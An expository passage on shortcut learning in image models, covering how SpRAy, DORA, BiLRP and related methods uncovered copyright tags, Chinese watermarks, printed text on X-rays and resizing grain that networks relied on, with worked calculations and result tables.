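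SpRAy first computes a relevance map for every picture in the class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP, but *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes that any attribution method could supply the maps. SpRAy then shrinks the maps to a common size, here 20 by 20 cells, and links each map to the few most similar to it. Finally, it looks for groups of maps with many links inside the group and few to the outside, and displays them for a person to inspect.

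To find the groups, let *W* be a table with a 1 for each pair of linked maps and a 0 for every other pair, and let *D* be a diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links. The method computes the eigenvalues of

*L* = *D* − *W*

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. Suppose there are six heatmaps, three bright in the corner and three bright in the centre, and each is linked to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. If we add one link between the groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large jump after the second, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of *L* to compare classes of different sizes.

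Of the 20 classes, horses ranked first for well-separated groups in the Fisher vector heatmaps. There were four groups, in which the relevance lay on

- the horse and rider
- the tag in portrait-format pictures
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- the tag in landscape-format pictures.

The same analysis found only one group in the pictures themselves, and only one in the network's heatmaps. The tag covers so few pixels that it hardly affects how similar two pictures are, but it dominates the heatmaps of a classifier that relies on it.

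Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag, so finding it again was an easier test of SpRAy than the aeroplane pictures. The neural network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded each rectangular picture by repeating the pixels at its edges. When the picture shows an aeroplane in a clear sky, this adds plain blue bands at the top and bottom. SpRAy separated out a group of aeroplane pictures whose relevance lay on these bands. The researchers had missed this pattern when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye.

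The researchers tested the finding by changing the padding. Filling the bands with random noise lowered the aeroplane score more than any other padding they tried, while sky-blue bands raised the score of pictures without aeroplanes. The network that ignored the tag therefore had a shortcut of its own, though it still relied mainly on the aeroplanes. The researchers had added the padding during processing, so even a careful search through the original photographs would not have found it.

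SpRAy can miss a shortcut that is too common. If every horse picture had the tag in the same corner, the heatmaps would form a single group with no eigengap. A tag whose position varied would also be hard to find, because the method compares relevance cell by cell. Later methods described in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) group pictures by the relevance of a network's internal neurons, which depends less on position. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) points out that nobody can compare the eigenvalues of every class by hand in a very large dataset such as ImageNet, which also contains watermarks.

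### Recognising an artifact

SpRAy groups heatmaps by where the relevance lies, and the calculation does not distinguish a horse from a copyright mark. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* says that a person must decide whether an unusual group reflects valid or spurious behaviour. Here, that person has to recognise the mark as a copyright notice and know that the pictures came from a website where photographers often put them on horse pictures. Hurdles are harder to judge because they also appear with horses outside the dataset, just as water appears behind waterbirds.

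Sometimes the person needs to know how software processed the data. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) used SpRAy to study networks trained to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, and traced a shortcut to a preparatory step in which software removes the skull from the image. A doctor who did not know about that step could mistake the resulting pattern for a sign of the disease. Other researchers have tested how well people spot artifacts they haven't been told about, for instance by planting hospital tags in X-rays.

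## Chinese watermark detectors in networks trained on ImageNet

Some photographs in ImageNet have watermarks in Chinese characters, and by 2022 researchers had found that networks trained on ImageNet associate these watermarks with the class "carton". People usually adapt a vision network already trained on ImageNet to their own pictures instead of training one from scratch, so a watermark detector learned from ImageNet can end up in programs that have nothing to do with cartons.

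Researchers traced watermark detection in networks trained on ImageNet to individual units, whereas the evidence for the shortcut in the horse photographs came from heatmaps and edited pictures. A unit, or neuron, is one entry in a layer's list of activations.

### How DORA finds unusual units

In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) looked for such units without using photographs, because the dataset used for an audit may not contain what a unit detects. For example, one unit in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, responds to Star Wars imagery. ImageNet has no Star Wars pictures, so the ImageNet pictures that activate this unit most give a false idea of what it detects.

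DORA generates its own pictures for each unit. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the picture to raise the unit's activation, which produces an exaggerated image of whatever the unit responds to. It then measures how strongly every unit in the layer responds to that image. In a layer of *k* units, each unit *i* gets a list *r*ᵢ of *k* average activations, and the distance between two units depends on the angle between their lists:

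*d*(*i*, *j*) = √[(1 − cos(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)) / 2]

Suppose a layer has only two units, one for huskies and one for malamutes, a similar breed. The husky unit's pictures activate the two units at (10, 8), and the malamute unit's pictures activate them at (8, 10). The cosine between these lists is 0.98, so the distance is 0.11. If the second unit detected aircraft carriers instead, the lists might be (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the distance would be 0.71.

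An outlier detector then picks out units that are much more isolated than their nearest neighbours. Most units in a late layer respond to objects or parts of objects, so a unit that responds to watermarks should be an outlier. To test this, the researchers trained a network on 200 classes of ordinary pictures and 10 classes of handwritten digits, and checked whether outlier detectors flagged the digit outputs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, DORA's distance scored 0.87 with the detector they later used, compared with 0.53 for a distance based on correlation. Averaged over five detectors, however, the correlation distance scored slightly higher, at 0.80 to DORA's 0.76.

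In ResNet-18, a small standard network trained on ImageNet, DORA flagged a handful of the 512 units in the layer before the output. The generated pictures for one of them, unit 154, contained shapes like Chinese characters. When the researchers pasted random Chinese characters onto ordinary photographs, the unit's activation separated marked from unmarked pictures with a score of 0.94. Its closest neighbours in the layer were also sensitive to the characters. The network mostly labelled the generated pictures for this cluster "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" or "broom". The researchers found similar units in the networks MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121.

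A version of the distance that uses real photographs also led the researchers to the same watermarks. The outputs for "broom" and "safe" were close together, although brooms and safes look nothing alike. The researchers looked at the photographs that strongly activated both outputs and found that they had watermarks in common.

Not every unusual unit detects an artifact. In CLIP, the strongest outlier responded to white backgrounds, and the others seemed to respond to rare but real things. DORA could also miss an artifact that affected most of a layer, since the affected units would no longer be unusual. Unlike SpRAy, though, DORA can handle marks whose position varies between images.

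### Marks in four scripts

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) measured how widespread the problem was. They took 1,000 ImageNet pictures, left out two that already had Chinese watermarks, and made four marked copies of each of the other 998, one each with Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits. Each mark was a string of seven symbols at a random position. They drew the symbols at random from the 20 most common in each script, or from all ten digits, so the strings did not form meaningful words. They ran the pictures through 20 widely used networks trained on ImageNet.

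For each output class and each unit in the layer before the output, they calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC), written *A*. This is the probability that a randomly chosen marked picture gives a higher activation than a randomly chosen unmarked one:

*A* = P(activation on a marked picture > activation on an unmarked picture)

*d* = max(*A*, 1 − *A*)

A value of *A* near 1 means that marks raise the activation, and a value near 0 means that they lower it. Either way, the activation can be used to detect marks, so *d* is high. For example, a class with *A* = 0.04 has *d* = 0.96. A high *d* is hard to reach because pictures of different things already produce very different activations. If a mark raised the carton score slightly in every picture, *A* would stay near 0.5. It approaches 1 only when the mark's effect is larger than the usual differences between pictures.

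Chinese marks produced much higher scores than the other three kinds. Nearly all the networks had some output classes that were sensitive to them, and GoogLeNet had 285 out of 1,000. The affected classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" as well as "carton".

The marks in other scripts serve as a control. Any mark hides part of the picture and adds sharp strokes, which could shift some scores by itself. A network may also respond to writing because writing is real evidence that a picture shows a book jacket. The marks in the other scripts had the same number of symbols and the same font size, and the classes that responded to them most were things that bear text, such as web sites and book jackets. A network could learn that link from almost any collection of photographs. Brooms and aprons don't usually have writing on them, and even if they did, that wouldn't explain a stronger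 response to Chinese than to Latin. Their link to Chinese writing therefore probably comes from the way people gathered the training pictures.

This argument is weaker for cartons, which often have printing on them, some of it in Chinese. Chinese characters also tend to have more strokes than Latin letters of the same size, which may make them easier to detect, but this would not explain why the classes that respond most are brooms and safes rather than web sites. Cartons, brooms, aprons, safes and monitors are all sold online, and sellers often watermark their pictures. This may be why the watermarks are concentrated in these classes, though the experiment did not test it.

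Some classes had low values of *A* for Chinese marks, meaning their scores were higher when the mark was absent. Bykov and colleagues did not find this for the other scripts. The low values make sense if the marks are concentrated in a few classes. Suppose one in ten carton pictures has a mark but only one in a thousand dog pictures does. By Bayes' rule, seeing a mark multiplies the odds of "carton" over "dog" by 100. A network can reflect this by raising the carton score, lowering the dog score, or both. A researcher who looked only for high values of *A* would miss the classes whose scores are lower when a mark is present.

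*B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) reports several units that respond mainly to watermarks in a different kind of network. In this design, any unit's activation equals a weighted sum of the input pixels, with weights that depend on the picture and can be viewed as an image. In the 500 pictures that most activated one of these units, unit 341, it consistently responded to text in the picture or printed over it. The pictures came from only a fraction of ImageNet's classes, and some of those classes supplied far more of them than others. A mark therefore helps narrow down a picture's class, so a watermark detector can help the network reduce its training error. Some of the unevenness may come from real text, such as the titles on book jackets, because unit 341 responded to that as well.

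### Accuracy on marked pictures

A higher carton score doesn't change the network's answer if the correct class still scores higher. *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) measured the drop in accuracy with ImageNet-W, a copy of ImageNet's test pictures with a transparent Chinese watermark on each. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. *Mark My Words* reports an average drop of 10.6% across the networks tested, and suggests that the many sensitive output classes could explain it.

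As with the horse photographs, the original test pictures did not reveal the watermark shortcut, because they came from the same collection as the training pictures. According to *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma*, the shortcut affects nearly every modern vision model.

### Networks adapted to other pictures

*DORA* also tested whether the detectors disappear when a network learns a new task. DenseNet-121 had one unit that responded to Latin text and another that responded to Chinese characters. The researchers continued training the network on chest X-rays, allowing all its weights to change. The Latin unit's AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.81, and the Chinese unit behaved similarly. The retrained network therefore still encoded the marks, but the researchers did not test whether it used them to diagnose patients.

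An experiment in *Mark My Words* comes closer to testing whether a network uses its watermark detectors. The researchers froze a different network, DenseNet-161, and trained only a new output layer to sort pictures from another collection, Caltech-256, into 256 classes. The new outputs were also sensitive to Chinese watermarks. They then ranked the network's roughly 2,200 units by their *d* for Chinese watermarks, removed the most sensitive ones, and retrained the output layer.

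Removing 0.5% of the units (about 11) greatly reduced the new outputs' sensitivity to the marks. Removing up to 10% (about 220) reduced it further and had no significant effect on accuracy. The sensitivity had therefore reached the outputs mainly through a small group of units. Bykov and colleagues did not measure accuracy on marked pictures, so the experiment does not show how many mistakes the removal would prevent.

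This remedy requires knowing in advance which mark to look for, because the ranking depends on pictures with that mark pasted in. Removing the Chinese detectors would not necessarily affect the units that respond to Latin text.

### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

ImageNet has other shortcuts besides watermarks, including backgrounds and surface textures. Li and colleagues tested networks on several shortcuts at once, using ImageNet and UrbanCars, a dataset in which they controlled the misleading cues. They found that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut tended to increase its reliance on others, even with methods designed to combat shortcuts. They compared this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, and proposed a method called Last Layer Ensemble to reduce reliance on several shortcuts together.

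A version of the earlier bird calculation shows how this can happen even to an ideal predictor. Suppose a mark agrees with the label in 95% of training pictures, the background in 93% and the bird's shape in 90%, and the three cues are independent given the label. No cue outweighs the other two combined, so the best predictor picks the label that at least two cues indicate. If the backgrounds become random, the mark and the shape still determine the prediction whenever they agree, and the predictor is right 92.5% of the time.

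Suppose a developer removes the marks from all the pictures and trains the predictor again. Only background and shape remain, and background is slightly more reliable, so the predictor follows the background whenever the two conflict. It is right on 93% of ordinary test pictures. On pictures with random backgrounds it is right only 50% of the time, much worse than before the retraining. A developer who tests only for the shortcut they just removed would not notice this drop in accuracy.

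### Units that respond to both artifact and object

Removing sensitive units works best if some units respond to the artifact and little else. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, examined whether such units exist, using two datasets with known shortcuts. One contains photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign training photographs show a coloured calibration patch beside the lesion, and none of the malignant ones do. For testing, the researchers inserted patches into photographs of malignant lesions.

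They gave each unit a spurious score, based on heatmaps of the parts of a picture that the unit responds to. If *B*ᵢⱼ is the region that unit *i* focuses on in picture *j*, and *M*ⱼ is the region covered by the patch, the score is the average share of the unit's focus that falls on the patch:

*s*ᵢ = (1/*N*) Σⱼ |*B*ᵢⱼ ∩ *M*ⱼ| / |*B*ᵢⱼ|

In ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Units with scores above 0.7 focused consistently on the patch, and units with scores below 0.2 focused on the lesion. Many units scored in between and focused on the patch in some pictures and the lesion in others.

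Units with intermediate spurious scores also matter when removing a network's reliance on the patch. The network recognised only 37% of malignant lesions that had a patch. When the researchers disconnected all the units with scores above 0.7, this rose only to 40%, so most of the reliance on the patch must have passed through other units. Retraining the output layer on data with equal numbers from each group raised accuracy on the worst group to 71%, while the average spurious score only fell from 0.40 to 0.39. The network still encoded the patch about as much as before but combined its units differently.

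Le and colleagues also looked for a larger component of the network, spread over many layers, that handled the patch. They found connections whose removal made the network perform about equally well with and without a patch. But removing them also lowered its accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 57% to about 49%, so the connections also carried information about the disease.

Vision transformers, a newer design in which every part of a picture can directly influence every other part, had no clear patch units. The average score in one of them, ViT-B/16, was 0.23, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 16%, compared with 37% for ResNet-18. A network can therefore depend heavily on an artifact without having a unit that detects only that artifact, so a search for unusual units could find nothing.

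The low scores may be partly due to the method, because heatmaps for transformer units tend to spread over the whole picture and overlap less with a small patch. The study also did not use ImageNet watermarks, which may be easier to isolate than a calibration patch. A unit is only one direction in activation space, and an artifact could instead lie along a direction that combines many units, which researchers can also look for.

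### Text marks in CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2

In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) did this for three more recent models. CLIP and SigLIP learned by matching pictures with text, and DINOv2 learned from pictures alone. The researchers kept each model fixed and trained a small classifier on top of it to recognise ten ImageNet classes. They deliberately created a shortcut by adding each class's English name to its training pictures. They then put the wrong name on test pictures and chose the combinations that hurt the classifier's performance most.

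| Mark on the picture | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "husky" on cats | −42 points | −16 points | 0 |
| "church" on goldfish | −24 points | −12 points | 0 |

All three classifiers could have learned the shortcut, but the one built on DINOv2 did not come to depend on it. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 never learned to attend to written hints because its training involved no text. If so, the words were a reliable cue but not an easily available one. DINOv2 might still respond to the Chinese watermarks, because the ImageNet networks that do so also learned without text, picking up the look of the characters from labelled pictures.

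The researchers then tried to remove the marks' effect. They fitted a direction *v* of length 1 to the activations of marked and unmarked pictures, and subtracted each picture's component along it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*

They compared many ways of choosing *v*, and the table gives results for four of them on SigLIP. "Detection" measures how well the direction distinguishes marked from unmarked pictures, where 1 is perfect. "Loss remaining" is the share of the lost accuracy that was still missing after the removal.

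| How the researchers chose *v* | "husky" on cats: detection | Loss remaining | "church" on goldfish: detection | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.89 | 39% | 0.97 | 69% |
| Difference of averages, using a sparse autoencoder | 0.86 | 24% | 0.63 | 56% |
| Difference of averages | 0.88 | 11% | 0.77 | 19% |
| Main direction of paired differences | 0.51 | 4% | 0.54 | 15% |

The last method compares each marked picture with its own unmarked copy and finds the main direction of the changes. Of the four methods, it was the worst at detecting marks but the best at undoing their effect. The linear probe was the best detector, yet removing its direction left more than two-thirds of the damage on the goldfish pictures. A probe can detect marks from any reliable difference between marked and unmarked pictures, even if much of the mark's effect on the activations lies in other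 directions.

These percentages come from only 50 test pictures per class, so SigLIP's losses of 16 and 12 points amount to about eight cats and six goldfish. But the four methods rank in the same order for both classes.

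## Text marks on chest X-rays in a pretrained medical model

Features that a network learned without class labels can end up in programs built for other tasks, just as watermark detectors learned from ImageNet can. PubMedCLIP is a medical version of CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text. Eslami, de Melo and Meinel (2021), in *Does CLIP Benefit Visual Question Answering in the Medical Domain*, made it by training CLIP further on more than 80,000 medical images and their captions from journal articles. The training pulled each image's representation, the list of numbers the network produces for it, towards the representation of its caption. The image collection dates from 2018, so it contains no cases of COVID-19.

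Researchers call this kind of training unsupervised because nobody labels the images for a particular task, although people wrote the captions. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues found that PubMedCLIP gave COVID-positive X-rays similar representations because of text printed on them. A journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

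### A classifier built from two archives

Kauffmann and colleagues imitated the early months of the pandemic, when developers had few COVID-19 X-rays and combined them with older images. They took 2,597 X-rays from an archive of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all made at one hospital before the pandemic, and 535 from an archive on the website GitHub, of which 342 were COVID-positive and 193 negative. Cohen, Morrison and colleagues (2020) assembled the GitHub archive, described in *COVID-19 Image Data Collection*, from journal articles and websites, with patients from 26 countries. They extracted some images directly from PDF files and had no control over how the images had been processed before.

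Kauffmann and colleagues left PubMedCLIP unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its representations to detect COVID-19. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the classifier's accuracy on positive images and its accuracy on negative images.

| Test images | Positive | Negative | False positives | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70 | 70 | 14% | 88.6% |
| GitHub only | 70 | 25 | 40% | 75.2% |
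| NIH only | 0 | 45 | 0% | all correct |

The 40% false positive rate is 10 out of 25 images, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. Still, all ten of the classifier's false positives came from GitHub.

A rule could ignore the lungs and call every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative. It would have a balanced accuracy of 97% on the training images, because 94% of the negative ones came from the NIH, and 82% on the test images. The classifier's 88.6% is therefore less impressive than it looks, which a reader couldn't tell from the overall score alone.

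### BiLRP

Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to explain why a network represents two images as similar, which a heatmap for a single image can't do. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*. It splits a similarity score over pairs of input features, one from each image.

If Φₖ(*x*) is the *k*th number in the representation of image *x*, the similarity of two images is

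*y* = Σₖ Φₖ(*x*) · Φₖ(*x*′)

BiLRP first uses relevance propagation, the method behind the heatmaps of the horse photographs, to divide each Φₖ among the parts of its image. It then multiplies the shares. If part *i* of the first image contributes *r*ᵢₖ to Φₖ(*x*), and part *j* of the second contributes *r*′ⱼₖ to Φₖ(*x*′), the pair's share of the similarity is

*R*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *r*ᵢₖ · *r*′ⱼₖ

Suppose the representation has only two numbers. Φ₁ adds the strength of the printed text to the cloudiness of the lungs, and Φ₂ is the cloudiness alone. X-ray A has text of strength 4 and cloudiness 1, so its representation is (5, 1). X-ray B has text of strength 3 and cloudiness 1, so its representation is (4, 1). Their similarity is 5 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 21, which BiLRP divides as follows:

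| | Text in B | Lungs in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Text in A** | 12 | 4 |
| **Lungs in A** | 3 | 2 |

The pair of texts accounts for 12 of the 21 points and the pair of lungs for only 2. Erasing the text from B would remove the 12 and the 3, leaving a similarity of 6. In a deep network, as with single-image heatmaps, the shares may not match the effects of erasing parts of an image this closely, and they are guaranteed to add up to the similarity only if the network has no constant offsets.

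Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a network that counted matching digits in two six-digit sequences, a task for which they knew the right explanation. BiLRP's explanations were closer to the right one than those of the three simpler methods they tried. They also applied BiLRP to a standard image network that gave nearby frames of a sports video similar representations. Much of the similarity came from a stationary corner flag behind a moving footballer, so it did not show that the network could follow him.

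### Text on the X-rays

For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, BiLRP connected the annotations printed on one image to those printed on the other. The classifier inherits this similarity because its score can be written as a weighted sum of similarities to the training images *x*ᵢ:

*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ αᵢ *y*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) + θ

A positive score means COVID-19. An annotated X-ray can therefore get a high score by resembling annotated COVID-positive images, whatever the patient's lungs look like.

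The annotations also differ between the archives. NIH images tend to have a mark in the upper right corner, and heatmaps showed that the classifier used this mark as evidence against COVID-19. The mark makes the classifier more likely to label the NIH test images negative, which is correct for all of them. The negative images from GitHub lack the NIH mark, and their annotations vary much more. Because these images have little that favors a negative label, the classifier groups many of them with the positive images from the same archive.

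BiLRP needed only pairs of images, so the analysis required neither a classifier nor knowledge of which archive an image came from. Kauffmann and colleagues also plotted PubMedCLIP's representations on a two-dimensional map, where the clusters matched the archives better than they matched the diagnosis, but a reader can see this only if somebody has coloured the points by archive. There was already reason to suspect the text marks, however, because DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) had reported in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that other networks relied on annotations in the same GitHub archive.

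The false positives could also arise because many of the GitHub archive's negative images show other kinds of pneumonia, including SARS and bacterial infections. These are harder to tell from COVID-19 than most NIH images, so even a classifier that looked only at lungs would probably make more mistakes on them. The heatmaps suggest that the annotations are the more likely cause, but Kauffmann and colleagues did not report testing this directly by erasing the text and classifying the X-rays again.

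### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

Kauffmann and colleagues did make such a change to ordinary photographs. They compared CLIP with SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which learn from pictures alone. Both methods make two altered copies of each picture, for instance by random cropping and colour changes, and train the network to give the copies similar representations. The comparison also included a fourth network of the same general design, which had learned from class labels. They trained two linear classifiers on each network, one to distinguish eight kinds of truck and the other to distinguish sixteen kinds of fish.

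BiLRP indicated that CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins matched the trucks themselves. All three models matched fish pictures by the people holding the fish, and CLIP relied particularly on faces. The researchers then added a logo to every truck picture, separated the fish pictures with people from those without, and reweighted the ones with people so that no class dominated.

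| Training | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Class labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The truck experiment is a good test because BiLRP's result implied a particular kind of mistake. When every picture had a logo, 55% of the errors made with CLIP came from labelling other kinds of truck as "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% for the other networks.

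The fish results are harder to interpret because only BarlowTwins did much worse when people were present. SimCLR did about equally badly with and without people, and the network trained on labels lost more accuracy on the pictures without them. The types of mistake are more informative. With SimCLR and BarlowTwins, more than 70% of the errors put a fish into one of the six classes that most often appear with people, such as coho salmon and sturgeon, compared with 55% for the network trained on labels.

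To repair CLIP, the researchers found the feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text, removed some of them, and retrained the truck classifier. A feature map is the grid of activations that one learned filter produces as it scans the picture.

| Feature maps removed | Trucks | Trucks with logo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
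| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five maps recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, about 18 of the 400 test pictures, without harming performance on the original pictures. Removing twenty also removed something the classifier needed to recognise trucks. Kauffmann and colleagues did not report trying this repair on PubMedCLIP.

### A defect detector that depended on image resizing

Factories use anomaly detectors to find faulty products. Defects are rare and varied, so these detectors usually learn only from pictures of good products and flag anything that looks different. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple one, D2Neighbors, which compares a new picture *x* with the stored pictures *u*ⱼ of good products, pixel by pixel:

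anomaly score = softminⱼ ‖*x* − *u*ⱼ‖²

The soft minimum is roughly the distance to the nearest stored pictures. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector reports a defect. It worked well on bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood, with an average F1 score of 0.92 out of 1. The F1 score combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct.

Heatmaps were bright on the defects but also on parts of the background. To see why, the researchers rewrote each picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to very fine, and used relevance propagation to divide the score among the patterns as well as the pixels. Much of the background's contribution came from the finest patterns (high frequencies), which capture details such as wood grain and toothbrush bristles.

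This implied that the detector would be sensitive to changes in fine detail, so the researchers changed how software shrank the pictures. The original method discarded some pixels, which left a rough grain. The new one blended neighbouring pixels, which made the pictures smoother. Image quality improved, but the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, and its F1 score fell to 0.80.

Suppose, for example, that grain adds 6 to every picture's score, a defect adds 5, and the threshold is 9. A good product scores 6 and a defective one 11, so the detector classifies both correctly. Smoothing removes the grain from new pictures but not from the stored ones, which might halve the grain's contribution to 3. The defective product would then score 8, below the threshold, and pass inspection.

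A version of the detector that summed absolute differences instead of squared ones fell further, from 0.93 to 0.74. Squaring gives more weight to a large difference in one place, such as a scratch, and less to many tiny differences across the picture. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a pretrained network, also fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring every picture before training and testing brought D2Neighbors back to 0.93 on the smoothly resized pictures and raised PatchCore to 0.96.

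### Data or learning method?

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that shortcuts in unsupervised learning come less from the data than from the model and the way it learns. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and printed text often helps. SimCLR and BarlowTwins are trained to recognise two crops of the same picture. A person in the centre usually appears in both crops, while a logo in the corner often appears in only one or neither. Both methods therefore reward information that the network can recover from either crop, which resembles the redundancy condition for natural latents.

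Comparing CLIP with the other two can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, because CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web and the others from ImageNet. Comparing SimCLR and BarlowTwins with the network trained on labels is fairer, since all three saw ImageNet pictures. BiLRP indicated that the network trained on labels matched the fish and the other two matched the people, so the training method does make a difference. But labels are also data, and these labels named the kinds of fish in the test. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) gives broader support for an effect of training method. Across 64 image models, the training objective strongly affected whether models that resembled each other on one dataset also did so on another, while architecture and size seemed to matter little. However,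 the study did not look for artifacts, and objective, architecture and size often go together in real models.

Using the same training method on different pictures is a better test of the data's role. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) examined LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web pictures used to train an open version of CLIP. More than half of the pictures contained text, and about 15% of all caption words also appeared in the picture. Lin and colleagues trained a CLIP model on about 100 million pictures after removing those where software detected text. They measured how similarly the model represented a word printed in a picture and the same word in a caption. The similarity score was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for the original CLIP and 0.368 for the open version.

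The filtered collection was also much smaller than the other two, which could have lowered the score by itself. But a model trained on 128 million unfiltered pictures scored 0.268, so size probably explains only part of the difference.

In smaller experiments, the same group trained CLIP models on sets of three million pictures, all containing text. When none of the caption words appeared in the picture, one network design reached 19.3% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 20.4% it reached with randomly chosen pictures. When every caption word appeared in the picture, it reached only 1.2%. The training objective was the same both times, but in the second set the network could match pictures with captions just by recognizing the written words.

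DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained with disease labels also learn the X-ray shortcut. They trained networks on COVID-positive images from GitHub and negative ones from the NIH. These networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Swapping the letters that mark the patient's left or right side between a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches did. The available shortcuts also differ between datasets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors for individual properties such as sharpness and contrast. These properties distinguished COVID-positive from negative images in COVIDx, an open dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three others curated by medical professionals.

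Kauffmann and colleagues are therefore right that the learning method helps determine which cues a network picks up, but their experiments don't show that it matters more than the data. The two are closely connected in models trained on tissue slides. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that all ten models tested strongly encoded the hospital a slide came from, partly through its staining. Classifiers built on them tended to mistake a cancer for another type from the same hospital. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the problem persists in current models and attributes it to training that rewards a network for capturing whatever recurs in the data. Staining recurs because each hospital prepares its slides in its own way.

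### Which dataset the artifact belongs to

PubMedCLIP's training images predate COVID-19, so it could not have learned a link between printed text and the disease from them, and searching them would have revealed no misleading sign of it. The model's sensitivity to text came from its earlier training, where text in an image helped identify the caption. The link to COVID-19 came from the archives that Kauffmann and colleagues later combined, and the sensitivity became a shortcut feature only when their classifier used it.

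An artifact can therefore come from one dataset and the variable that tracks it from another. Inspecting the second dataset isn't enough to predict the shortcut either, because the same logo caused errors in the truck classifier built on CLIP but hardly affected the one built on SimCLR. In the defect detector, every stored picture had the grain, so the grain wasn't linked to any label. It still affected the score because the formula counts every difference between pixels, and it caused errors once the factory's software changed.

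Kauffmann and colleagues recommend repairing the pretrained model so that every program built on it benefits, but some of those programs may need the variable that tracks text. Lin and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about pictures, once on pictures without text and once on pictures that all contained text. The version trained without text did better on ordinary questions (71.2% vs. 68.9%) but worse on questions that required reading (13.7% vs. 19.1%). A program that has to read the marker for a patient's left side would need some of the features that are removed when the model is repaired to ignore text.

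## Hospital tags planted in X-rays to test whether people can find them

The shortcuts described so far were all found by someone, so they cannot show how often a search misses one. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this by planting artifacts in training pictures and checking whether common tools for explaining networks would reveal them. Their example was an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

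### Models with a known shortcut

The researchers used X-rays of children's hands sorted into five stages of growth, X-rays of knees sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset they picked one class and altered its training pictures by adding a small tag (the letters "MGH" on the hand X-rays), adding vertical stripes, or slightly blurring the background. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but the blur is not.

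They then checked that each network had really learned the artifact, using what they call a spurious score. For a network *f* and the altered class *c*, this is the probability that adding the artifact to a picture changes the network's answer to *c*, for pictures that it did not already assign to *c*:

score = P(*f*(*x* with artifact) = *c* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *c*)

Suppose a network classifies 100 untagged hand X-rays as stages other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag makes it classify 90 of them as pre-puberty, its score is 0.90. The researchers counted a network as reliant if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three artifacts. They excluded networks in between, which follow the artifact only some of the time. The results therefore concern strong shortcuts, which should be the easiest to detect.

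With both kinds of network available, the researchers could compare explanations in three situations:

- **Known artifact.** They compared a reliant network's explanation of a picture containing the artifact with an ideal explanation that highlights only the artifact. High similarity is good.
- **Cause for concern.** They compared explanations of ordinary pictures from reliant and normal networks. High similarity is bad, because someone who has only ordinary pictures would get no warning.
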